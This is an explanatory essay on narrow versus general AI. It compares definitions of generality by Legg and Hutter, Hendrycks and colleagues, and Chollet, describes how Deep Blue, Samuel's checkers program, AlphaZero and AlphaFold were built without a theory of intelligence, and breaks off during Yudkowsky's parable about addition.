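# Narrow and general AI, and whether either can be built without a theory of intelligence

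## What "narrow", "general" and "understanding" mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make machines do things that take intelligence when people do them. A narrow AI is competent in one or a few domains, such as chess or sorting photographs, and its makers have to redesign or retrain it before it is useful in others. A general AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), can do, or learn to do, tasks across most of the domains that humans can master.

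Engineers did not need an agreed account of intelligence to build narrow systems that beat every human at one task. Researchers disagree about whether general ability can come about in the same way. Some think a theory has to come first, others think enough training will do, and others doubt that there is a single general intelligence for a theory to describe. Most of this disagreement is real, but part comes from using "general" and "understand" in different senses.

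### Bees, beavers and people

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky explain the distinction with animals. A bee is good at building hives but doesn't build dams, and a beaver is good at building dams but can't learn to build a hive. A human who watches them can learn to do both. They thought the AI programs of their day were like the bee. IBM's Deep Blue, for example, had beaten the world chess champion but could not even play checkers.

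Learning sets the human apart in this comparison. We can imagine a machine that covers many domains the beaver's way, with a thousand separate built-in skills and no means of adding another. Used loosely, "general" AI includes both that machine and one that learns, but people who try to define the term precisely disagree about which should count. Bostrom and Yudkowsky leave open whether human intelligence is truly general, and claim only that it applies far more widely than any other animal's.

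Breadth is also separate from level of performance. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and can do nothing else, while a pupil with average marks in every subject has breadth without excelling at anything. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, offers a reason why people confuse the two. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it brilliantly must have learned it, using abilities that would also help with many other tasks. Great skill at one hard task is therefore decent evidence of breadth in a person, but it may be no evidence of breadth in a program, which need not have acquired the skill that way.

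### Where the words come from

The ideas of narrow and general AI are much older than the term AGI. Chollet compares the views of two pioneers of the field. In 1968, Marvin Minsky defined AI as machines performing tasks that would require intelligence in a human. The other view, which Chollet traces to John McCarthy, is that a machine must handle tasks it has never seen and that nobody prepared it for. A collection of narrow programs could meet Minsky's definition but not McCarthy's.

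Mark Gubrud proposed an early definition of AGI in 1997, in a paper on nanotechnology and international security. The name spread later. Bostrom and Yudkowsky still call it an "emerging term of art" for "real" AI, and cite a volume that Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin edited in 2007. They write that researchers agreed programs like Deep Blue lacked something, and were coming to agree that it was generality. The term therefore began as a name for what existing programs lacked, which partly explains why people have since defined it so differently.

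The philosopher John Searle's 1980 distinction between "weak" and "strong" AI is different from the one between narrow and general AI. Weak AI, in his sense, treats the computer as a useful tool for studying the mind. Strong AI is the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind and understands things. The number of tasks a machine can do doesn't settle whether that claim is true. If Searle was right, a machine could do everything a person can do and still understand nothing. Later usage has blurred the two distinctions. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, for example, complain that "strong" AI lacks a clear definition of intelligence, then turn directly to the quest for generally intelligent machines. The dispute over theory and training is about what a machine's builders understand, not Searle's question of what the machine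 understands.

### Legg and Hutter: a sum over all environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to define generality mathematically. They looked for common features in psychologists' definitions of intelligence and arrived at their own: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent here is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds with observations and a reward. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins the coins if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are heavily biased, an agent that keeps count of the results will find a better policy.

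The formal version adds up an agent's results over every environment:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

The agent is π, and μ is one environment from E, the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose rewards never total more than 1. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Because K appears in a negative exponent, each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

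Suppose there were only two environments, a simple one of 2 bits and a complex one of 5 bits. Their weights would be 2⁻² = 0.25 and 2⁻⁵ ≈ 0.031.

| Agent | Score in the simple environment | Score in the complex environment | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 + 0.016 = 0.141 |
| Perfect specialist in the complex environment | 0 | 1 | 0.031 |
| Perfect specialist in the simple environment | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |

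The mediocre generalist scores well above the agent that has mastered the complex environment, as one would hope from a measure of generality, but below the agent that has mastered only the simple one. An agent can therefore raise its score by being broad or by being good at simple things. In the full sum, the second effect is limited, because a specialist can never score more than the weight of its own environment, and the weights of all the environments add up to at most 1.

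In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter apply the measure to a very crude learner. It keeps a table of its observations, its actions and the rewards that followed. Nine times in ten it takes the action with the best record, and otherwise it acts at random. They argue that this learner ranks above Deep Blue, despite being far worse at chess, because it can pick up at least some regularity almost anywhere, while Deep Blue can do so only on a chessboard.

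Simple environments get more weight for two reasons. The first is technical. There are infinitely many environments, and equal positive weights would not add up to a finite total. The second is Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. Shown the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone says the next is 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits all four and gives 58. Legg and Hutter regard the preference for 10 as part of intelligence, and they chose the weights so that agents with this preference score higher on average. The weights depend on an environment's complexity, not its difficulty, so a complex environment can still be easy, such as one with an intricate structure that gives full reward whatever the agent does.

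*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. This objection is fundamental because, without the razor, the particular weights lose most of their justification, and those weights determine which agent ranks highest.

A smaller worry is that K, the length of the shortest program, depends on the programming language, or strictly on the "reference machine" that runs the program. Legg and Hutter answer that switching machines changes the length by at most a constant, which is small for any reasonable machine. This is less reassuring for short programs, which carry nearly all the weight, than for long ones. Adding three bits to the simple environment in the table would make all three agents tie at 0.031.

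Nobody can calculate the measure exactly either, because no program can compute K for every input. Legg and Hutter accept this and say they have offered a definition, not a test. Legg and Veness later worked on an approximation. The same difficulty affects AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score. AIXI weighs every environment it might be in and picks the action with the best expected future. It is a precisely specified ideal, but no computer can run it.

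Even people might not do well on this scale. Legg and Hutter say that much of the human brain is specialised for handling input from the human senses, and wonder whether some learning algorithms might rival us across the full range of environments.

### Hendrycks and colleagues: a sum over human abilities

Using a human as the standard can avoid that oddity. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". Versatility is breadth and proficiency is level of ability, and the definition requires both.

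To make this testable, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of statistical work on test results. They take ten broad abilities from the theory and weight each at 10%. Their scores for two of OpenAI's language models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025), are below.

| Ability (10 points each) | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
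|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From spelling to understanding long documents | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic through to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems that no learned routine will solve | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and updating words, sounds and images | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining what one has recently learned | 0 | 0 |
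| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling things fluently and without inventing them | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Perceiving, reasoning about and producing images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Hendrycks and colleagues call this profile "jagged". GPT-5 gets full marks in mathematics and none in storing new memories, a category in which it has to recall things like a grocery list from earlier in the day or the ending of a story the user showed it yesterday. Both models get all four of their retrieval points for fluency and none for avoiding made-up facts. Users often miss gaps like these because a strength in one area can compensate for a weakness in another. For example, a model with no lasting memory can reread an entire codebase each time someone asks about it, if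 the code fits in its working memory. Hendrycks and colleagues regard this as an inefficient workaround that fails when a task needs weeks of accumulated context.

The paper acknowledges that the total score is less trustworthy than the profile of separate scores. A system with full marks everywhere except for a zero in memory storage would score 90% despite being unable to store new memories. The paper also accepts that other weights would be reasonable, and that graders could reach different scores because they check the tasks by hand instead of running an automatic test. The framework leaves out physical skill. It also leaves out economic value, because a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions. OpenAI and Microsoft, by contrast, have reportedly considered defining AGI as an AI able to generate $100 billion in profit.

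In August 2026 the Hendrycks and colleagues project page still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 57% is the score for GPT-5, a 2025 system, and does not measure its successors.

The harder problem is whether tests made for people measure the same thing in a machine. In people, results on quite different mental tests correlate, so a moderate number of tests can indicate how someone would do on many others. Psychologists also assume that the person taking the test hasn't practised for it, but a model's training data may include the questions or similar ones. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording the questions for this reason. Rewording helps with memorised answers, but it doesn't address Chollet's point about chess, that a machine can acquire a skill in a way that tells us little about its other abilities.

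### Chollet: how fast a system learns

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it knew beforehand, how much experience it needed and how different the new tasks were from the old ones. He objects to measuring skill itself because developers can increase it by writing their own knowledge into the program or by supplying practically unlimited training data. He imagines a big lookup table that responds to any situation by finding the nearest one on file and repeating the action stored there. With a dense enough set of examples, the table could master any video game, but it would be no better prepared for anything else.

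Chollet describes degrees of generalization rather than a yes-or-no line between narrow and general. At the bottom is a noughts-and-crosses program that has every position worked out in advance and so never encounters anything new. Next is a classifier that can tell cats from dogs in photographs it hasn't seen, as long as they resemble the ones it learned from. A household robot that could walk into an unknown kitchen and make coffee would have broad generalization within one field of activity. At the top are systems that can take on entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. Chollet reserves "generality" for the form of this ability that covers the range of human experience. The bee is near the bottom of this scale, however good its hives are, because the scale measures how far a system can generalize.

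Chollet also built a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), in which the solver has to work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. The puzzles are meant to be easy for people and hard to solve by memorising. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of families of AGI definitions, finds that a definition by performance can be loose enough for existing systems to pass trivially, while Chollet's can be so restrictive that it measures a knack for one kind of puzzle. The criticism of Chollet's definition seems fair when applied to ARC, but it has less force against the underlying idea, since one could measure learning efficiency on other tasks.

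All these definitions involve choosing tasks and deciding how much each one counts. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that this is unavoidable. On his account, a claim that a system is general has no definite meaning until one states the set of tasks, how often each comes up, what counts as success and what resources the system may use. "Human-level" fails as a definition because it leaves open which human, which tasks and which tools. His paper is a single-author preprint with some ambitious theorems, but this part doesn't depend on them, and the definitions above support it. Legg and Hutter count every computable environment, give more weight to simple ones and put no limit on computing power. Hendrycks and colleagues count ten human abilities equally. Chollet discounts performance that comes from prior knowledge or practice, which the other two definitions don't do. Hendrycks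 and colleagues could therefore rate a model trained on most of the written record much higher than Chollet would, even if they agreed on the facts.

### What a builder may understand

"Nobody understands AI" can mean at least three things, and they are not equally true.

It can mean that nobody has a theory of intelligence, meaning an account of the principles by which any system solves unfamiliar problems that is good enough to design such a system from. Legg and Hutter open their paper by conceding that "nobody really knows what intelligence is". A way of measuring intelligence isn't such a theory, just as people had thermometers long before they had a sound theory of heat. AIXI comes closer because it states a principle that covers every computable environment, but no computer could run it, so engineers can't build it.

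It can also mean that the builders do not understand their method, the procedure that produced the system. For a hand-coded system, people write the rules. For a trained system, an algorithm adjusts a large set of numbers, the weights, using data or trial and error until the behaviour is good enough. Builders know their methods well enough to carry them out and repeat them, but knowing why a method works as well as it does is harder. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs with a preface from 2020, attributes the field's famous advances mostly to experiment and engineering. He reports some intuitions about why the results come out as they do, and leaves a comprehensive theory of deep reinforcement learning (trial-and-error training of large neural networks) to future work. Researchers' expectations were also unreliable. Until 2013, Plaat recalls, they widely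 thought neural networks too slow and inaccurate to be useful in games.

Finally, it can mean that nobody can explain the finished system's workings, the computations that take it from a particular input to a particular output. Such a system is opaque, even though people can observe its outputs. Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine a bank whose program rejects black mortgage applicants although it never receives their race. If the program is a complicated neural network, finding out why may be nearly impossible. If it is a decision tree, a chain of explicit yes-or-no questions, an auditor may discover that it relies on addresses in poor neighbourhoods. A competent engineer can know the training procedure for both programs equally well, yet only the neural network is opaque, so knowing how a system was trained isn't enough to explain its workings.

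Understanding how a system works also doesn't provide a theory of intelligence. Legg and Hutter's table-keeping learner is simple enough for anyone to write in an afternoon. The programmer would know exactly why it took each action but would learn nothing about how people solve unfamiliar problems. Chollet similarly says that the builders of champion chess programs learned how to build a chess program but little, if anything, about human cognition.

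In 1958 Friedberg, an early experimenter with learning programs whom Chollet quotes, considered what it would take for machines to translate languages or run an organisation. He thought people would either have to turn those activities into a science exact enough to give the machine full instructions, or build a machine that could manage without full instructions. Building general ability the first way requires something like a theory of intelligence at the outset. The second approach requires only a method that works, though its users may end up with a machine whose workings they cannot explain.

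## How a narrow system is built without a theory of intelligence

Both of Friedberg's routes have led to chess programs of world-champion strength or better. IBM's engineers wrote most of Deep Blue's chess knowledge by hand. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gave its program AlphaZero only the rules and had it learn from games against itself. Neither team had a theory of intelligence, and a short argument explains why they could do without one:

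1. A well-defined task supplies its own measure of success.
2. A system that scores well on that measure is competent at the task.
3. To find such a system, people need either knowledge of the task or a way to search for a good solution, such as training. They don't need an account of intelligence.

If these premises are true, people can build a system that is competent at a well-defined task without a theory of intelligence.

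In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), the computer scientist Samuel listed the conditions he wanted a task to meet before he tried to make a computer learn it. The task should have definite, known rules, a definite goal, and at least one intermediate goal that is known to help, such as being ahead in pieces. There should be no known procedure that guarantees success, and people should know the activity well enough to judge the program's progress. Checkers met all these conditions, but Samuel admitted that many economically important problems don't have rules of this kind.

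### Deep Blue

The chess program Deep Blue worked out its moves during the game, so its programmers couldn't predict them. In principle, a chess program could instead use a giant table with a good move for every position, but Bostrom and Yudkowsky give two reasons why this would not have worked for Deep Blue. There are far too many positions, and a table filled in by hand would play no better than the programmers, none of whom was a world champion.

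It did this by looking ahead. The machine generated its own possible moves, then the opponent's replies, then its answers to those replies, and so on. It could rarely follow a line to the end of the game, so it stopped at some depth and scored each position there, with higher scores better for the machine. It then worked backwards from those scores, assuming the opponent would always choose the lowest-scoring move and choosing the highest-scoring move on its own turns. Programmers call this procedure minimax.

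Suppose the machine can play A or B, and the opponent has two possible replies to each.

| Machine's move | Score after first reply | Score after second reply | Score if the opponent replies well |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| A | −2 | +3 | −2 |

The best score in the table is +3, but the machine can get it only if the opponent makes a mistake. A good opponent will answer A with the reply that leads to −2, and B with the reply that leads to 0. The machine therefore plays B, the move with the best worst-case score.

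The machine can reach this decision without looking at every position. Suppose it has already found that B guarantees at least 0. It then looks at the first reply to A and finds −2. The opponent can always choose that reply, so A is worth at most −2, which is worse than B, and the machine can skip the +3. This shortcut, alpha-beta pruning, never changes the score of the best move. Here it skips one position out of four, but in a real game the skipped reply would have a whole tree of further moves beneath it.

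The saving depends on the order in which the machine examines moves. If it had started with A, it would have had to look at all four positions. In *Deep Blue*, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) explain that the chips in the machine they built therefore tried promising moves first, beginning with captures of valuable pieces by less valuable ones.

Most of Deep Blue's chess knowledge was in how it scored positions. Its chips could recognise about 8,000 patterns, each with its own value, and a position's score was essentially the sum of the values of the patterns in it. One table gave the value of a rook based on its file, or column of the board. The value depended on whether an enemy pawn stood on the file, what else blocked the way and how central the file was, with extra points if it was close to the enemy king. People devised or tuned the large majority of these patterns and values by hand.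 Automatic tools helped in two places, and one tool led the team to raise the values for pawns that shelter a king.

Garry Kasparov, the world champion, beat an earlier version of the machine 4–2 in February 1996. Campbell and colleagues then decided that the search was good enough and spent most of their time before the rematch on the scoring. They expanded it from about 6,400 features to more than 8,000, adding some in response to particular problems in the Kasparov games or in practice games against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. Grandmasters also prepared a book of about 4,000 opening positions by hand. A database of 700,000 grandmaster games biased the machine towards accepted opening moves, and another database held the solution to every position with five or fewer pieces.

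The rest of Deep Blue's strength came from speed. It had 480 special-purpose chess chips, each able to search 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. During the 1997 rematch, the whole machine averaged 126 million positions a second in its longer searches. In three minutes it could examine every line about 12 moves deep, counting each side's moves separately, and it followed forcing lines much further. It won the match 3.5–2.5.

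Deep Blue's makers did not need to know how Kasparov thought. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, recalls that one of his original goals in designing a predecessor of Deep Blue was to see what would happen if an older type of chess machine were made a thousand times faster. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, puts Deep Blue's speed at 200 million positions a second and Kasparov's at two. If these figures are roughly right, Kasparov played almost as well as the machine with a hundred-millionth of the search. The engineers succeeded without reproducing whatever he was doing instead.

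Deep Blue's search method would also be useful for checkers, because minimax and alpha-beta pruning need only a list of legal moves and a score for each position. Samuel based his checkers program on a general scheme that Claude Shannon had described for chess in 1950, and Plaat notes that programs for chess, checkers and Othello all combined a search with a scoring function. Deep Blue's own scoring function would be useless for checkers, which has no rooks, bishops or castling, and so would its opening book and endgame database. Its hardware was also specific to chess. Campbell and colleagues describe the move-generating circuit as "effectively a silicon chessboard".

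Deep Blue's engineers could therefore have used what they had learned to build a checkers machine, but Deep Blue itself couldn't play checkers. The design also didn't suit every board game. In Go, according to Plaat, minimax did much worse than a 2006 method that sampled lines of play at random.

### Samuel's checkers program

Deep Blue's makers knew a lot about chess or could hire people who did. Samuel had much less to work with in 1959. He gave his program the rules of checkers, a sense of direction, and what he called a "redundant and incomplete" list of features that might matter in the game. He didn't specify how much each feature mattered or whether it was good or bad. After 8 to 10 hours of play, the program could beat him.

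Samuel's program looked ahead by minimax, as Deep Blue later did, and learned how to score positions. It used 16 of 38 available features at a time, each multiplied by a weight. Samuel fixed only one other term himself, which gave credit for having more pieces than the opponent. At each turn, the program compared the score it had given the board one turn earlier with a new score obtained by looking several moves ahead. The new score was usually the better guide because it came from positions closer to the end of the game. If the new score was higher, the old one had probably been too pessimistic, so the program gave more weight to the features that had counted in its favour and less to those that had counted against it. Over many games, its quick judgement of a board came to resemble the result of a longer calculation.

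To tell whether the changes were helping, Samuel had the program play against itself as Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta adopted Alpha's weights. If Alpha lost too often, usually three times, the program set Alpha's most important weight to zero, in case small adjustments had led it to a dead end. Features that contributed little went to the back of the list, and others took their place.

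The learning was erratic at first. After 28 games, people who had played the program described it as better than average, yet it still couldn't win a standard ending with two kings against one. In 1967, Samuel reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* that a much improved version still couldn't beat checkers masters. His work is good evidence that a program can learn to outplay its programmer, but not that this method could produce a program that matches the best players.

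It also shows how little theory a builder may need, since Samuel lacked a good theory of checkers and of learning, as well as a theory of intelligence. He would have preferred a set of features that didn't overlap, but "no one knows enough about checkers to define such a set". Experts seemed to use some concepts that he couldn't define well enough to program, and he found some of his features more or less by accident. He also described knowledge of the basic principles of machine learning as rudimentary.

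### AlphaZero

Samuel still had to supply the features. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero did without them. The program's neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move, written **p**, and a predicted result for the game, written v, where −1 is a loss, 0 is a draw and +1 is a win. The weights start out random, so the first games are little better than random play.

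To choose a move, AlphaZero simulates many continuations from the current position. It favours moves that the network considers likely, moves that have led to good positions in earlier simulations, and moves it has not yet tried much. The number of times it has explored each move gives a second set of probabilities, π. When the game is over, the rules determine the actual result, z. Training then adjusts the weights, θ, to make this quantity smaller:

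$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises bad predictions of the result. If the network predicts +0.6 for a player who then loses, the penalty is (−1 − 0.6)² = 2.56, compared with 0.36 if the game is drawn. The second term is smallest when the network's own probabilities match those from the search. The search's probabilities are usually better because it has looked ahead, so the network gradually learns to produce similar probabilities without searching. The next search then starts from better guesses. The basic idea is close to Samuel's, though the network also has to find its own features. The last term discourages large weights.

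In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, after four hours of training, during which 5,000 specialised processors generated games. Stockfish followed Deep Blue's approach, using hand-made features and an alpha-beta search. In a 100-game match, the fully trained AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It searched about 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish searched 70 million. The two programs ran on different kinds of hardware, so we can't determine from the match exactly how much of AlphaZero's advantage came from its algorithm. AlphaZero also discovered for itself the twelve openings that people play most often. Whatever else it learned is stored in its weights, which researchers have since studied.

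Silver and colleagues used the same algorithm, with almost the same settings, for shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. In shogi it overtook the champion program in under two hours of training. But they had to train a separate copy for each game, and a network trained on chess can't play shogi. The method was more general than the systems it produced, each of which was as narrow as Deep Blue by the usual definition, although making the next one took far less human work.

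AlphaZero was given no chess strategy, only the rules, but the rules of chess contain a lot of information. They determine exactly what position follows from any move, so the program could simulate as many practice games as the hardware allowed. They also determine who has won. Someone who wanted to train a machine to run a company would have no comparable rules for working out the result of each decision or judging success.

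### AlphaFold

Scientists had a good deal of theory about how proteins fold, but couldn't turn it into rules that would predict a protein's shape. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and biologists had tried for more than 50 years to predict the shape from the chain. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), a paper from DeepMind, explains that simulating the physics had not solved the problem because the calculations were too large, a protein's stability depends on its surroundings, and the forces were hard to model accurately enough.

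AlphaFold instead learned from examples. It receives a protein's sequence of amino acids, along with sequences from related proteins. The related sequences help because amino acids that change together during evolution are often close to each other in the folded protein. The network then predicts the position of every atom except the hydrogens. Training adjusted the network's weights to reduce the distance between its predicted positions and those in structures that laboratories had worked out. The main source of these structures was the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. Jumper and colleagues also used a trained network to predict structures for about 350,000 further sequences, kept the high-confidence predictions, and trained a new network on a mixture of these and the laboratory structures.

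The test was CASP, a contest that began in 1994. As *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* explains, entrants predict the shapes of proteins while other groups determine them by experiment, and independent assessors compare the two. Predictions had improved only slowly up to 2016. In the 2020 contest, AlphaFold's typical error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, against 2.8 for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work, as *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* notes.

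AlphaFold relied on knowledge as well as data. Jumper and colleagues built facts about proteins and geometry into the network. For example, the distances between any three amino acids must be able to form a triangle, so they arranged part of the network's calculations around such triangles. Rothman (2023), in *Starting at Go*, stresses that AlphaFold also depended on decades of laboratory work. The team combined the two resources in the third premise, knowledge of the task and a way to search, without using a theory of intelligence.

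### What made these tasks suitable

| System | What people supplied | What it learned | Where the feedback came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | Rules, search, about 8,000 chess features, opening and endgame databases | Almost nothing | Test games and matches, which people studied |
| Samuel's program | Rules, search, a list of possible features | Which features to use and their weights | Its own look-ahead and games against itself |
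| AlphaZero | Rules, search, a network design and a training procedure | How to judge positions and moves | Results of games against itself |
| AlphaFold | Protein data, a network design that reflects physics and geometry, and a training procedure | How to get from a sequence to a shape | Structures from laboratories |

In all four cases the inputs have a fixed format, there is a clear way to tell a better answer from a worse one, and the builders could get feedback many times. Getting feedback takes almost no effort in games. Determining a single protein structure can take months or years, but other scientists had already determined about 100,000 of them.

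In Live Science's *What Is Intelligence?*, an article for the twentieth anniversary of the match, Murray Campbell of the Deep Blue team pointed out that chess and Go are also convenient because both players can see everything on the board, which is rarely true of practical problems. Complete information isn't essential, since the program Libratus beat leading poker players in 2017 without seeing their cards, though poker still has fixed rules and a score.

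### Is the argument sound?

The second premise depends on having a good measure, so the argument applies to a task only to the extent that its measure is good. Samuel noticed that if he reversed the sign of the term for having more pieces, his program would learn to play "give-away" checkers and get better at losing its pieces. Such mistakes are easy to spot in a board game, where winning is the whole task, but harder when the score only stands in for what people want, as it would for a program meant to give good advice.

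The builders may have had a small piece of a theory of intelligence, since looking ahead and learning from mistakes are arguably part of what intelligence is. This is a reason to doubt the third premise, especially for AlphaZero, whose method worked on three games. But minimax works only against an opponent, and AlphaZero's search works only when the rules are known, so neither is yet an account of how any system solves unfamiliar problems.

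A more common reaction in 1997 was to dismiss Deep Blue's competence because it only searched "blindly" through millions of moves. McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, agreed that the machine wasn't intelligent but thought this was the wrong reason. He argued that any explanation of intelligence will be in terms of smaller steps that are not themselves intelligent, just as a single neuron isn't. If a grandmaster's skill comes largely from comparing the board with 10,000 positions studied in the past, we call it insight because the grandmaster is unaware of the comparisons. The same process would look blind if a computer did it and we could watch.

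McDermott thought Deep Blue lacked breadth. It could win at chess, but couldn't recognise a chess piece or talk about the game it had just won. He called it a "little bit" intelligent, and compared people who denied that it really thought about chess to people who deny that aeroplanes fly because they don't flap their wings. This seems right, and it supports the second premise: a system can be competent at a task whatever its internal calculations look like. He also expected no "Grand Unified Theory of Thought" any time soon, but thought researchers would find useful theories of more limited abilities along the way. His forecasting record was mixed. A year earlier he had told his students that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players.

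Bostrom and Yudkowsky report that some researchers complain that people stop regarding an ability as intelligent as soon as a machine has it. Chess is the standard example. Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, told Live Science that in the 1950s people thought of chess as something clever people were good at, and so as a good test for machines. By the 1970s, he said, it was clear that the techniques behind better chess programs had nothing to do with general intelligence, and chess lost its status as a test. If Haigh is right, people changed their minds about two decades before Kasparov lost, so the change can't simply have been an excuse for his defeat.

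The change was also reasonable, because people had assumed that a machine would need broad abilities to play chess well and then learned that it didn't. The complaint is fairer against someone who drops every test after a machine passes it and never says what would count instead. The argument about narrow systems doesn't depend on how this dispute is settled, because it is about competence and not about which systems should be called "intelligent".

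### Where the argument stops

Repeating the argument for more tasks only leads to the machine with a thousand built-in skills and no way to add another. The first premise requires a task that somebody has already defined, so the argument doesn't cover tasks that nobody prepared the system for. It therefore shows that narrow competence doesn't require a theory of intelligence, but leaves open whether general competence does.

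In 1959, Samuel distinguished two approaches to machine learning. One was to design a program to learn certain specific things, which worked on the computers of the time but meant reprogramming it for each new application. The other was to start with a randomly connected network and train it by reward and punishment, which he thought should lead to general-purpose learning machines. He chose the first because the networks people could build then were tiny compared with the nervous systems of animals. As far as he could tell, the second approach needed bigger machines, and he didn't claim that it also needed a theory.

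## The view that general AI needs a theory first

Others have argued that the bigger computers Samuel hoped for won't be enough, because people first have to find out how intelligence works. Engineers building chess programs could skip this step because the rules of chess define success, but no such rules exist for problems that nobody has foreseen.

### McCarthy's estimate

John McCarthy organised the 1956 Dartmouth conference that launched AI as a field. According to BBVA OpenMind's *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*, he said in 1978 that AI would need 1.7 Einsteins, two Maxwells, five Faradays and the funding of 0.3 Manhattan Projects.

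The numbers are a joke, but they add up to nearly nine of the greatest physicists in history and less than a third of the cost of the Manhattan Project. McCarthy evidently thought AI lacked ideas more than money. The ideas didn't all have to be theories, since Einstein and Maxwell were theorists but Faraday was mainly an experimenter, and Maxwell's equations built on Faraday's laboratory findings.

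The estimate also leaves open whether the discoveries must come before the engineering. McCarthy had come closer to saying they must in 1972, while defending his laboratory's military funding. He wrote that "some major stroke of genius is required and possibly more than one", and that human-level AI might follow within a few years. He couldn't tell how many discoveries it would take, so he estimated the wait at between five and five hundred years.

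McCarthy had noticed that computers outperformed people at tasks that needed only mental mechanisms researchers already understood. He therefore thought the basic job of AI research was to identify more of these mechanisms and program them. This fits the founding conjecture of the Dartmouth conference, that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence accurately enough for a machine to simulate it. The conjecture implies that a full description would be sufficient for building AI, but not that one is necessary, and AlphaZero later learned to judge chess positions without anybody describing how a grandmaster does it. McCarthy could still have been right that broader abilities require understanding the mechanisms first.

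### A parable about addition

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Artificial Addition*, gave a fuller argument as a parable. He imagines people who can add by instinct but don't know how they do it. Their engineers build calculators by paying experts to type sums into a giant table, which covers numbers up to one hundred. If someone enters 200 + 200, the calculator reports an error. Experts predict that no calculator will add as well as a twelve-year-old for at least a century.

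Adding more special cases won't get the experts far. A complete table of sums for the whole numbers from 0 to 100 needs 101 × 101 = 10,201 entries. A table for numbers up to a thousand needs about a million entries, and one for numbers up to a million needs about a trillion. However many sums the experts enter, the calculator still can't do any sum outside the table.

Column addition needs only the 100 sums of two single digits and a rule for carrying. To add 27 and 16, you add 7 and 6 to get 13, write down the 3, carry the 1, and add it to 2 and 1 to get 4. The answer is 43. The same steps work for 200 + 200, and for numbers so long that nobody has added them before.

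The engineers in the parable can't find this method because they don't realise that numbers have parts. Their programs store "thirty-seven" as a label whose only meaning comes from its links to other labels. A real computer chip, Yudkowsky points out, can add large numbers because it represents each one as an ordered string of bits, and anyone who understood this would no longer need the table.

Nobody in the parable looks for that insight. Some want to enter more sums. Others want a calculator that learns from sets of apples, as children do, or one that picks up arithmetic by reading the web. Others would evolve one, scan a brain, or wait until 2031, when computers will be as powerful as brains. One suggests training neural networks, which would do arithmetic without their creators understanding how. Pessimists think the nature of arithmetic is too hard for humans to discover. Yudkowsky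 thinks they all mistake their own confusion for a property of arithmetic. He concludes that "clever strategies for bypassing your ignorance lead to shooting yourself in the foot".

Addition has a short rule and intelligence may not, so Yudkowsky adds an example from the history of AI, the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. If your burglar alarm goes off, there was probably a burglar, but if you then hear that there was a small earthquake, a burglar becomes less likely. Standard logic handles this badly, because in it a conclusion that follows from some facts must still follow when you add more. Researchers invented dozens of special logics to get around the problem, and had to keep patching them.

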